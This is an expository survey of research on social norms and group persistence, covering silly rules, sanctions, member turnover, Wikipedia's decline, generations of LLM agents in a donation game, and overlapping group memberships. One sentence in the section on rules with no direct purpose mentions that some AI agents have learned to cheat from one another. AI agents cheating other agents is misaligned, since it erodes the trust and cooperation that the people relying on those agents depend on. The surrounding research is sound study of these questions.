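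### Rules with no direct purpose

Groups also classify conduct that seems to affect nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) cites a study of the Awá, a people in Brazil who live partly by hunting. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. On nine trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. Their mockery suggests that these customs are rules and not just habits.

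Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that "silly" rules help members judge whether the group still enforces its important ones. They call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Such a rule may still mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

In their model, 100 agents share a known set of rules and meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair is a potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider then breaks the rule that applies to the meeting unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting to show that they will punish.

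Agents know everything except the share of punishers in the group, which they estimate from the agents they meet. They can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. If we ignore the payoff lost to signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

Silly rules add meetings to the model without replacing the important ones. If 90% of meetings fall under silly rules, an agent observes ten partners for every meeting that matters. These extra observations help most when agents are unsure. An agent that has seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates that 60% of the group are punishers, and one more non-punisher lowers its estimate only to 59%. If a shock leaves it with the same estimate but only as much confidence as two observations would give, one more non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, and the agent may leave a group that is still worth belonging to.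 With many silly rules, it can check the new estimate at little risk before the next important meeting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings in three situations:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Agents' confidence in their estimates | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | High | More members leave, and more groups collapse |
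| False alarm | 60% | Low | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Real decline in enforcement | 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the false alarm, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In the real decline, a quick collapse was better, because members could expect to lose by staying.

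In the stable group, silly rules can do more harm than good, because members who are already confident about enforcement learn little from the extra meetings but still lose payoff by signaling in them. When 60% of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average from a meeting under an important rule. Members are the victim half the time, so they gain an average of 0.1 from each such meeting. If 90% of the rules are silly, a punisher signals ten times for every meeting under an important rule, so staying is worthwhile only if each signal lowers their payoff by less than 0.01. When each signal lowered it by 0.02, the simulated groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

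The benefit also depends on the assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. If some people object to odd clothing but ignore theft, then a member who watches them enforce a dress code learns little about whether they will protect anyone's property. The model is more convincing for groups in which the same people enforce both kinds of rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that if many AI agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, people would have fewer chances to see others enforce rules and might lose confidence in the important ones too. Losing confidence could also matter among AI agents, since some have learned to cheat from one another.

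### Practice at punishing

In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported a different benefit of silly rules in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents were neural networks that started with no language and no concept of a rule. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward.

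Eight agents at a time moved around a small two-dimensional world and ate berries worth 4 points each. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, which made the cause hard to identify.

Agents could also fire a beam at one another. Normally, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour to the others. Any agent that hit it while it was marked gained 15 points overall, but the group still lost 20. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce the law.

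The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- With no forbidden berries, agents never learned to avoid the poison.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, they did learn, because punishment came much sooner than the effects of the poison. Once they had learned, their total reward was higher than without rules, even after subtracting the cost of punishment.
- With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, they learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly. In the middle of training, these populations also earned the most reward.

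The agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to obey, because breaking a taboo brought no immediate penalty until others could aim the punishment beam well. The taboo on the harmless berry gave them more offenders to practise on, which also improved their enforcement of the important taboo. Punishing works the same way whichever berry an offender has eaten, whereas an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately in order to obey.

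To check this explanation, Köster and colleagues placed individual agents in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training had less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

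The extra taboo raised total reward only for a time. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage was statistically significant in two of the ten stages of training. Each punishment for eating the harmless berry reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, while a poisoned agent lost 3 points for each berry it ate. To offset the 20 points, a punishment therefore had to keep some agent from eating about seven berries while poisoned. Once agents punish well and avoid the poison anyway, the extra taboo can prevent few further losses.

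An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), varied the difficulty of the problem. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act. It also generally helped more in larger groups, where agents saw more offences and didn't have to travel as far to punish them. None of these trends was perfectly regular.

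The researchers supplied both the taboos and the reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment doesn't explain where either comes from. It is also a limited guide to LLM agents, which already have language and some knowledge of human norms when they join a group. They don't need to practice aiming a beam, but they may still have to learn which rules a particular group enforces.

### Learning norms from sanctions

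Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) let agents work out the classification for themselves. Every agent could see a public record of sanctions. Each time one agent had a chance to punish another, the record showed what the first agent had seen and whether it had punished. Agents could not see one another's rewards or decision rules. The researchers compare the record to a shared database of when drivers honked at one another, from which a self-driving car could learn the customs of a new city.

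Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The designers also gave agents a motive to punish whatever their classifier predicted the group would punish. If a few agents happened to punish the same behaviour early on, the classifiers learned the pattern and more agents joined in, so punishment that began by chance became a norm. In two simulated problems that required collective effort, this bandwagon effect reduced free riding and led agents to cooperate in the same way, which raised their rewards.

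But a bandwagon can also form around a useless or harmful norm, as Boyd and Richerson's result would suggest. The method also treats every failure to punish as approval, even though a driver who doesn't honk may not have been paying attention. Because the designers built in the motive to punish, the agents never had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether LLM agents can learn norms from sanctions without such a purpose-built design. Two established agents and a newcomer discussed difficult exam questions. The established agents followed an arbitrary norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer followed the norm too, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

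Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet. They did better when an added component compared their messages with those of the established agents and revised the newcomers' messages to fit, but success varied widely with the norm and the model.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case. Newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. Components designed to focus on sanctions reduced the copying but did not stop it.

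Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues tested whether LLM agents would also copy less by limiting answers to 200 words and adding habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying the habits. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models in the earlier tests, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

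The test is hard because a newcomer can't tell from "No response." what it did wrong. Human groups also often punish with silence, but a newcomer among people can usually ask someone what the rule is. The main newcomer model, Gemma 3 4B, was also small, and there was only one newcomer at a time. If newcomers that copied habits indiscriminately then enforced them, a group could acquire silly rules that nobody intended.

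## What makes a group last when its members change?

Rewards and penalties can keep current members following the norms, but members leave, and their replacements have to learn the norms from the start. A group that loses members may keep its norms, its identity (whatever makes people regard it as the same group), both or neither. A school replaces nearly all its pupils within a few years, and may rewrite its rules as well, but the town still regards it as the same school. A choir that disbands has ended, even if its singers still meet for dinner.

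### Small groups and large ones

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, traced how groups gained and lost members in two sets of records. One covered 142 months of papers by more than 30,000 authors in an online physics archive. The other covered 52 weeks of calls between more than 4 million customers of a mobile phone company. The researchers inferred the groups from who wrote papers together and who called whom.

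They linked two people who had written together or called each other enough around a given date. They then found groups using a method called clique percolation, which starts from a set of people who all have links to one another. Each set had four people in the phone records and three among the physicists. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan are one such foursome, and Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve are another. The two foursomes share three people, so the method puts all five in one group. It keeps swapping one person at a time until it can reach no new foursome. If Eve also belongs to a foursome with three people from her climbing club, that foursome shares only Eve with the first group, so it counts as part of a separate group and Eve belongs to both.

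The detected groups look like real social groups. Links within groups were on average 5.9 times as strong as links between groups in the phone records, and 2.9 times as strong among the physicists. Members of a phone group also tended to be close in age and live in the same area. But the phone analysis included only groups of six or more, which contained about 11% of the customers.

To measure turnover, Palla and colleagues compared a group's membership at two dates:

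overlap = members at both dates ÷ everyone who was a member at either date

If a group of ten replaces two members between two dates, eight people belong on both dates and twelve belong on at least one, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. An overlap of 1 means nobody has joined or left, and 0 means none of the earlier members remain.

Small groups lasted longest when nearly all their members stayed from one date to the next, while large groups lasted longest with more turnover. One small group of physicists lasted 52 months around the same three people, while another with high turnover lasted nine months. A large group with steady membership broke up after four months, but one that kept gaining and losing members lasted much longer.

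Palla and colleagues suggest that a small group depends on a few strong relationships and lasts as long as they do. If all the members know each other, one departure removes half the ties in a group of four but only 4% in a group of fifty, so a large group can more easily spare any one member. But it is also more likely to lose someone. If each member has a 2% chance of leaving in any month, a group of three has about an even chance of staying complete for a year, while a group of fifty has almost no chance. The larger group therefore needs recruits to last, as a school or a company does.

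The study can't establish that turnover makes large groups last, because a thriving group also attracts recruits. A busy field of physics, for example, would both draw in new authors and keep its existing ones publishing. The method may also produce part of the pattern. Twenty physicists who published a few papers together and then stopped would look like a large group that never changed and soon ended. This can't explain the phone records, which showed the same contrast between small and large groups. But those records covered only a year, and the analysis of lifetimes left out groups that still existed at the end, so the phone records are weak evidence about groups that last for decades.

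Members with a larger share of their ties outside the group were more likely to leave. Yet the physicists' groups lasted longest when they had a moderate share of outside ties, so some contact with other groups may help a group last even if it leads some members to leave.

The researchers also needed a rule for deciding when a group was still the same group. The supplement to *Quantifying social group evolution* describes a group of six merging with a group of nine to form a group of fifteen. The new group has an overlap of 9/15 with the larger group and 6/15 with the smaller, so the method counts it as a continuation of the larger group and records the smaller one as ended. The six might think their own group had survived, especially if the new group adopted its name and rules.

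### How an arbitrary norm outlives its founders

Phone records can show that a group has lasted, but not whether its norms have. In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment in which they introduced a norm into a group and tracked it as they replaced the members one at a time. They used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People normally estimate the movement at about 4 inches, according to *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976).

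In one version, three of the experimenters' collaborators sat with one real participant and announced that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, one collaborator left and a new participant came in. Once all the collaborators had gone, the experimenters replaced the participants in the same way.

The early participants went along with the exaggeration and passed it on. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) describes how it survived for several replacements after the last collaborator had left. But it kept shrinking, because each newcomer gave somewhat lower estimates than the people they had learned from. If, for example, each generation keeps 80% of the gap between its predecessors' estimate and the natural 4 inches, an estimate of 15 inches falls to 7.6 after five generations and 5.2 after ten, even though every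 newcomer mostly copies the others.

Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, report that Jacobs and Campbell concluded that any lasting belief must have some value of its own, because social influence alone could not withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

MacNeil and Sherif thought the planted norm had failed because it was so extreme and allowed almost no variation. They ran the experiment again with two broader norms, 9–15 inches and 15–21 inches. Groups with no planted members settled on about 4 or 5 inches. The table shows how many estimates still fell within the planted range after the last planted member had left.

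| Generation without collaborators | Norm of 9–15 inches | Norm of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had met a collaborator. Most estimates in the moderate-norm groups still followed that norm, while the extreme norm had almost disappeared from the other groups. The percentages are rough because each norm was tested in only two groups. The participants also had little at stake, and nobody punished them for disagreeing, so a norm that members enforce might last longer.

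An arbitrary norm may not decay at all if newcomers have no reason to prefer another. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan in which three players each named a number, without talking, and tried to make the total match a target. At least 25 procedures would work. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, even though others were just as easy. Groups that started with a difficult one had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. The experimenters taught each newcomer the procedure, so the players did not have to pass it on themselves.

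Norms also last longer when it is hard to tell whether an alternative would be better. Caldwell and Eve asked chains of five people to build towers out of dry spaghetti and modelling clay, with more money for taller towers. Each builder saw photographs of the previous two towers, and each chain started from one of two designs chosen by the experimenters. In some chains, the builders believed that their tower would have to survive a series of tests before anyone measured it. There were no tests, but these builders copied more, and their later towers still resembled the original design. In the other chains, the later towers resembled it no more than they would have by chance.

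A group can keep a good practice even as its members are replaced. Baum and colleagues had groups of four choose between red word puzzles, which paid each member 10 cents, and blue ones, which paid 25 cents but came with a wait. Every twelve minutes, a newcomer replaced one member. A puzzle took about a minute to solve, so with a three-minute wait, red paid about 10 cents a minute and blue only about 6. The higher payment for blue made this hard to notice. Yet all six groups with the three-minute wait strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Members could discuss the choice and explain it to newcomers, so nobody had to work out alone which color paid more per minute.

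### Wikipedia and its newcomers

Newcomers to a laboratory group usually stay until the end of the session, but volunteers can leave if they dislike how a group treats them. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, and then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the way editors dealt with this growth helped end it.

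To protect the encyclopedia's quality, Wikipedia editors wrote formal policies and built software to help enforce them. One program, ClueBot NG, eventually undid more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within about five seconds. By mid-2008, 75% of new users received their first message from an automated or semi-automated tool, and that message was often a warning.

Halfaker and colleagues found that the proportion of Wikipedia newcomers who meant well had held steady in recent years, but fewer of them were still editing two to six months after their first session. Other editors were rejecting more of their contributions, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay, especially if the rejection came through a software tool. Newer editors also found it harder to change the written policies. Researchers had earlier compared Wikipedia to the long-lived commons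 that Elinor Ostrom studied, partly because Wikipedia's editors could revise the rules they worked under.

One rival explanation is that the encyclopedia was nearly finished and needed fewer editors, but fewer than 0.4% of its articles were rated "good". Another is that people had found other things to do online, such as Facebook, which spread during the same years.

In the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated most of the analysis on 769 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a site where anyone can start a wiki. The average wiki also grew for a few years and then declined. As a wiki aged, newcomers became less likely to stay and norms became harder to change. Newcomers whose edits were rejected were more likely to leave. These wikis began in different years, so a single outside event such as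 the rise of Facebook can't easily explain the pattern. Software rarely rejected edits on these wikis, which suggests that a wiki can decline without Wikipedia's automated tools.

The rules that protected quality probably drove away some newcomers who would have become good editors. It is less clear how much of the decline this explains, because edits weren't rejected at random in either study. A newcomer whose first edit is clumsy may be more likely to have it rejected, and also less likely to stay whether or not it is rejected.

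The pattern extends beyond wikis. The University of Washington (2025) reports that Hill's team also studied sites about subjects such as rock climbing and open-source software, and that new content on successful sites typically rose steeply, then began a gradual decline after five to seven years. In the summary of a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Hill argues that newcomers still arrive but communities have become less open to them, which may be a rational response to new problems. An established wiki has fewer gaps to fill and more content to damage than a new one, so it gains less from a good edit and loses more from a bad one. But if it turns away too many newcomers, it may eventually have too few editors to protect its content.

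Wikipedia's norms have been more stable than its pool of editors. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) traced links between the site's norms over fifteen years and found that early features of the network had survived or become more prominent. The core norms, such as neutrality and civility, are broad enough for editors to reinterpret without replacing them. A group can also lose its common identity while its members stay. According to Moffett, most societies that split do so because their members no longer agree on who belongs.

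### Generations of LLM agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether a norm of giving could develop among LLM agents as some of them left and others took their place. Twelve agents with the same underlying model played a version of the donation game:

1. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, agents met in pairs, and one could give up any amount so that the other received twice as much.
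2. No two agents met twice, so a giver could not expect repayment from the same partner. But givers could see how generous their partner had been in the previous round, and some of what that partner's own partner had done before.
3. The six agents with the most units stayed for the next generation. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and wrote strategies of their own.

The experiment ran for ten generations, with five populations for each model. Giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. In the example strategies Vallinder and Hughes print, a first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40% of its units, and a tenth-generation Claude agent planned to start with 62%. In the GPT-4o examples, the planned opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

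Even with Claude, only three of the five populations became cooperative. Those three had started with average gifts of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the other two had started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. But with only five populations, there would be a one in ten chance of the three most generous being the ones that became cooperative even if starting generosity made no difference.

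Two processes could explain the difference between models. If generous agents ended up richer, more of them survived to pass on their strategies. In the best Claude population, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o population. The newcomers' own tendencies may also have mattered. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this second explanation separately, but Jacobs and Campbell's norm decayed in a similar way, because newcomers kept pulling it in the same direction.

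People in a group often have different tendencies, which may partly cancel out. AI newcomers that all run on the same model are likely to share a tendency, so even a slight one could add up as many members are replaced. The experiment tested only one game, and all the agents in each population ran on the same model. The models date from 2024, so newer agents may behave differently.

### What agents can inherit

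An LLM agent can leave its successor an exact written record, whereas people pass on their norms through memory, example and conversation. An exact record removes copying errors but doesn't stop norms from drifting. The newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment received the survivors' strategies word for word, and giving among GPT-4o agents still declined. The prompt had told newcomers to modify the advice. An instruction to follow it exactly might have preserved the strategies better, but it might also have preserved bad ones.

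A record may also preserve things that were never norms. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, newcomers copied the established agents' personal habits along with the rule they enforced. A successor that inherits a long memory could make the same mistake and may have no older member to correct it. To make a norm last, it would therefore be better to record which breaches members punished, and why, than to log only what everyone did.

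Inherited memory can change values as well as preserve them. In *MicroVerse*, each agent has a fixed profile and one it can revise. Comparing the two shows how far the agent's stated values have changed, though it may not act on them.

### When every member changes at once

An operator who updates the model behind a group of agents can change every member's dispositions at once. Suppose 24 agents share one model and keep the same names, roles and memories after an update. By Palla and colleagues' measure, the membership overlap is 24/24, or 1, but all 24 may now judge a breach differently, or be more or less willing to punish it.

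In a human group that changes gradually, established members can correct each newcomer. When a model update changes every member at once, no member has the old dispositions, and the old norms survive only in the written record and in whatever the new model shares with the old one. If the members know about the update, they may also doubt that the others will keep to the norms. A norm depends on members expecting each other to follow it, so this doubt could weaken the norm even if the new model would have followed it.

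Ashery and colleagues' tests of committed minorities suggest what could happen when a group's model is updated, because their agents, like an updated model, began with memories of choices they had never made. When nobody opposed the letter Q, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents kept using it, while Llama 3.1 agents dropped it. A group that switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 might therefore lose a convention that all its members had agreed on. The letter M, which Llama 3.1 agents favour, would probably have survived the switch.

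Wars and revolutions can replace many members of a human institution quickly, but not all of them at once, so some old members remain to teach the new ones. MacNeil and Sherif give the example of American soldiers who, before the Second World War, addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" The old soldiers at first taught this custom to the conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still used it. The custom made little sense to the conscripts, who came from a society without such forms of address and had a better chance of becoming officers themselves.

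Vallinder and Hughes note that the break between generations in their experiment could represent companies moving poorly performing agents to a new model. But half of the agents survived each break, and the newcomers ran on the same model as the survivors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a whole group moves to a different model.

An operator could make an update more like ordinary turnover by updating a few agents at a time. The others could then sanction the updated agents for breaking the group's norms, and the operator could stop if the norms began to weaken. A group whose agents run on models from several companies already has some of this protection, because the companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day. Operators can also go back to the old model if it is still available. But the company that supplies it may withdraw it, and the agents and the people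 who work with them may have no say in when that happens.

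## What happens when an agent belongs to several groups?

A hedonic game puts each agent in exactly one group, but a person may belong to a family, a firm, a church and a football club at once. The German sociologist Georg Simmel called this the intersection of social circles. He thought that a person's combination of circles helps make them an individual, since few other people share it. Later sociologists concluded from his work that memberships that cross one another soften conflict.

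### Why crossing memberships might keep the peace

Suppose a town of 100 people is half Catholic and half Protestant, and also half miners and half farmers. If all the miners are Catholic, a miner who spends his time with other miners never meets a Protestant, and a dispute about wages also sets one church against the other. If each trade instead has 25 Catholics and 25 Protestants, about half of a miner's workmates belong to the other church. Some of his opponents in a dispute about church schools will be his allies in a dispute about wages, so he has a reason not to make lasting enemies of them.

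The sociologist Peter Blau turned the first part of this argument into a general principle that intersecting social differences promote relations between groups. *Intersecting Social Affiliations and Intermarriage* (Blau, Beeker and Fitzpatrick, 1984) tested it with marriage rates in 125 large metropolitan areas. Marriage is a demanding test of contact between groups, but it doesn't measure conflict. Lewis Coser had applied the idea to conflict in the 1950s. RESDAL, a Latin American research network on security and defence, quotes his argument that conflicts which crisscross "prevent basic cleavages along one axis". He thought that people who take part in many conflicts don't stake their whole personality on any one of them.

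Some evidence supports this. Kalantari, who studies organisations, compared 56 schools and found significantly more conflict where staff members' different identities divided them along the same lines, even after controlling for demographics and structure. But conflict may also push people into cliques with those most like them, which would produce the same pattern. ICCCR, a conflict resolution research centre at Columbia University, describes psychological research which suggests that people trust outsiders more when they see their own identities as multiple and complex. This made no difference to how much they trusted members of their own group.

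### Members link groups, and groups link members

Breiger (1974), in *The Duality of Persons and Groups*, showed that one table of memberships contains two networks. Here is a small example:

| | Choir | Council | Chess club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing people's rows shows which people share a group. Ann and Ben are both in the choir, Ben and Cara are both in the chess club, and Ann and Cara have no group in common. Comparing groups' columns shows which groups share a person. Ann links the choir to the council, and Ben links the choir to the chess club. If A is the table and Aᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged, the product AAᵀ gives the network of people, and AᵀA gives the network of groups. If Ben leaves the choir, he loses his tie to Ann, and the choir loses its only tie to the chess club.

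Breiger applied this to a study from the 1940s of 18 women who attended 14 social events in an American town. Of the 153 possible pairs of women, 139 had attended an event together. He then removed the four events that shared at least one guest with every other event. Only 30% of the pairs still had a tie, and two cliques appeared, of eight and six women. Apart from one extra woman in each, they matched the cliques of seven and five that earlier researchers had found by laboriously rearranging the attendance table. The clique percolation method that Palla and colleagues used has to infer groups from people's ties, whereas Breiger's method needs only a list of who belongs to which groups.

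The four events connected the cliques and also made the division between them harder to see. A shared member or event can carry help, information or quarrels from one group to another. Game theorists have used the donation game to study whether such overlap makes members more willing to help one another.

### Evolutionary set theory

Tarnita, Antal and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations*, modelled N agents spread over M groups, which they call sets. Each agent belongs to K of the sets. It is either a cooperator, which pays c to give a partner b, or a defector, which gives nothing. Each generation has the following steps:

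1. Agents play the donation game once with every other agent for each set they share, so two agents with three sets in common play three times.
2. Each agent picks someone to imitate, and is more likely to pick an agent with a high total payoff.
3. It copies that agent's strategy, apart from rare random changes.
4. It also copies that agent's memberships. But with probability v, it explores instead, joining K sets at random.

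Successful agents draw imitators into their sets, so the population's structure changes along with its behaviour. If everyone met everyone, defectors would always do better than cooperators. Tarnita and colleagues asked how large b/c must be for cooperators to outnumber defectors on average.

A cooperator receives b from each cooperator it shares a set with, and pays c for everyone it shares a set with. Cooperators spread if this leaves them better off than the average agent. In a large population, the condition is

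b·g − c·z > (b − c)·h.

Here z is the average number of sets that two random agents share. The average g is the same, except that pairs with different strategies count as zero. The average h is the number of sets that the second and third of three random agents share, counted as zero unless the first and second have the same strategy. Rearranging gives b/c > (z − h)/(g − h). Cooperation is therefore easier if agents share more sets with others who use the same strategy.

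Tarnita and colleagues calculate these averages for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect whom agents imitate. Strategies and memberships then spread almost by chance, and it is possible to work out how they mix by tracing who copied whom.

Any two agents have a common ancestor, the last agent from whom both descend by a chain of copying. Measured in units of N generations, the time τ since that ancestor is 1 on average and follows the distribution e^(−τ). The chance that neither line has explored since then is e^(−ντ), where ν = 2Nv. If neither has, the two agents still share all K sets. If either has, their memberships are random relative to each other, and they share K²/M sets on average. Averaging over all possible values of τ gives

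z = K²/M + (K − K²/M)/(1 + ν).

The same method gives the chance that two agents have the same strategy, and hence g. Tracing three agents instead of two gives h. When random changes of strategy are rare, cooperators outnumber defectors if

b/c > [K/(M − K)](ν + 2) + [M/(M − K)](ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)].

### Moving too little and moving too much

Half of ν is the number of agents that explore in an average generation. With ten sets and one membership each, the formula gives these thresholds for a large population:

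| Agents exploring per generation | ν | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 12.5 |

If agents rarely explore, imitation draws them all into the same set, where defectors can meet and exploit every cooperator. If agents explore very often, they scatter before clusters can form, so a cooperator is hardly more likely to share a set with another cooperator than with a defector.

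Between these extremes, a cooperator occasionally moves into an almost empty set. If its first few companions also cooperate, they all do well, and agents elsewhere copy their behaviour and membership. A defector that joins does even better for a while, but as others copy it, the set becomes less rewarding and attracts fewer agents. By then, cooperators may have started again in another set. The clusters of similar tags in Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's simulation rose and fell in much the same way, and Tarnita and colleagues note that some of their sets could be labels that cooperators use to recognise each other.

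### One membership or several

Tarnita and colleagues also calculated exact thresholds for a population of 100 agents and ten sets, at the exploration rate that most favors cooperation. In some versions of the model, cooperators help only partners who share a minimum number of sets with them.

| Memberships per agent | Whom cooperators help | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone in the same set | 2.17 |
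| 2 | Anyone who shares at least one set | 3.13 |
| 2 | Only those who share both | 1.42 |
| 5 | Anyone who shares at least one set | 7.94 |
| 5 | Only those who share all five | 1.16 |
| 9 | Anyone who shares at least one set | 104.7 |

In the code-checking example, an hour's work saves a colleague three hours, so b/c is 3. That is high enough for cooperation when each agent belongs to one group, but not when each belongs to two, unless cooperators help only those who share both their groups.

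Extra memberships hurt indiscriminate cooperators because they make it harder to avoid defectors. If there are ten sets and memberships are random, two agents meet 10% of the time when each belongs to one set, 38% when each belongs to two, and almost always when each belongs to five. When each belongs to nine, any two agents share at least eight sets, so the groups barely divide the population.

The effect reverses when cooperators help only agents who belong to exactly the same sets. There are 45 ways to choose two sets out of ten and 252 ways to choose five, and in the formula these cooperators face the same threshold as if each agent belonged to one of 45 or 252 separate sets. A defector that explores at random is then unlikely to pick the same combination as the cooperators. Five memberships work best because choosing five out of ten gives the most combinations. Choosing nine gives only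 ten, and the threshold for a full match returns to 2.17.

This means that overlapping memberships can help cooperation in groups with norms if members judge partners by the combination of groups they share. Someone who shares a person's workplace, neighbourhood and church is a safer partner than someone who shares only one of them. But agents that insist on sharing all five groups turn away partners who share four. The threshold shows when cooperators outnumber defectors, but it doesn't measure how much agents help each other. A population of very choosy cooperators could pass it easily and still leave many agents without help when they need it.

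The method also applies to norms backed by sanctions. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, explain that under weak selection a single number, the structure coefficient σ, captures everything about a population's structure that affects which of two strategies is more common. Strategy A is more common than strategy B if

σR + S > T + σP,

where R is what A earns against A, S what A earns against B, T what B earns against A, and P what B earns against B. If everyone meets everyone in a large population, σ is 1.

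Suppose checking a colleague's code takes an hour and saves them an hour and a half, and people disapprove of anyone who refuses to help a donor, meaning someone who checks others' code. If everyone meets everyone, the disapproval must be as bad as losing 2 hours for donors to outnumber refusers. If there are ten groups and each member belongs to one, the formula of Tarnita and colleagues gives a σ of up to about 2.8 in a large population, and disapproval equivalent to losing 1.1 hours is enough. If each member belongs to two groups, σ is at most about 2.0, and the disapproval must be equivalent to losing 1.5 hours. Group structure can therefore make up for weak sanctions, but less so if members help anyone who shares any of their groups.

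### What the model assumes

Weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect whom agents copy, keeps the mathematics manageable but gives cooperators only a small advantage. Just above the threshold, they make up slightly more than half the population. In simulations with 40 agents, Tarnita and colleagues found that the predicted threshold was most accurate when payoffs had the least effect on copying. The threshold could be different where that effect is strong.

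The model also assumes that any agent can see and imitate any other, even one it shares no set with. Real people often know little about how well outsiders are doing. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) studies agents that compare themselves only with members of their own group. They play a public goods game that they can opt out of, and the share of cooperators can either settle at a steady level or keep rising and falling. Because the game is different, this doesn't show what imitation within groups would do when sets overlap.

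In some ways, AI agents fit the assumption about imitation better than people do. An operator can give a new agent the same instructions and accounts as a successful one, whereas a person who admires a colleague can't take over that colleague's friends. But an agent whose developer has fixed its behavior cannot imitate anyone. Its strategy would spread only if its owner made more copies of it or other owners chose the same model.

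Another assumption is that groups admit anyone. *A new approach to an old question* (2019) reports a model by Olivia Chu, Vítor Vasconcelos and Corina Tarnita in which larger groups are less likely to accept new members. Some agents therefore spend time as "loners", who belong to no group. Cooperation did best when the model allowed loners, because they keep groups small, and a defector in a small group can exploit fewer cooperators. The details are hard to assess because Chu (2025) still listed the full paper as in preparation.

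Groups can also interfere with each other's judgements. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) considers a population divided into groups that gossip separately, so each forms its own view of who deserves help. It assumes that high cooperation is generally harder to reach in such a population than in a single group. One reason is that an agent who refuses to help someone her own group considers bad may look unkind to a group that considers him good.

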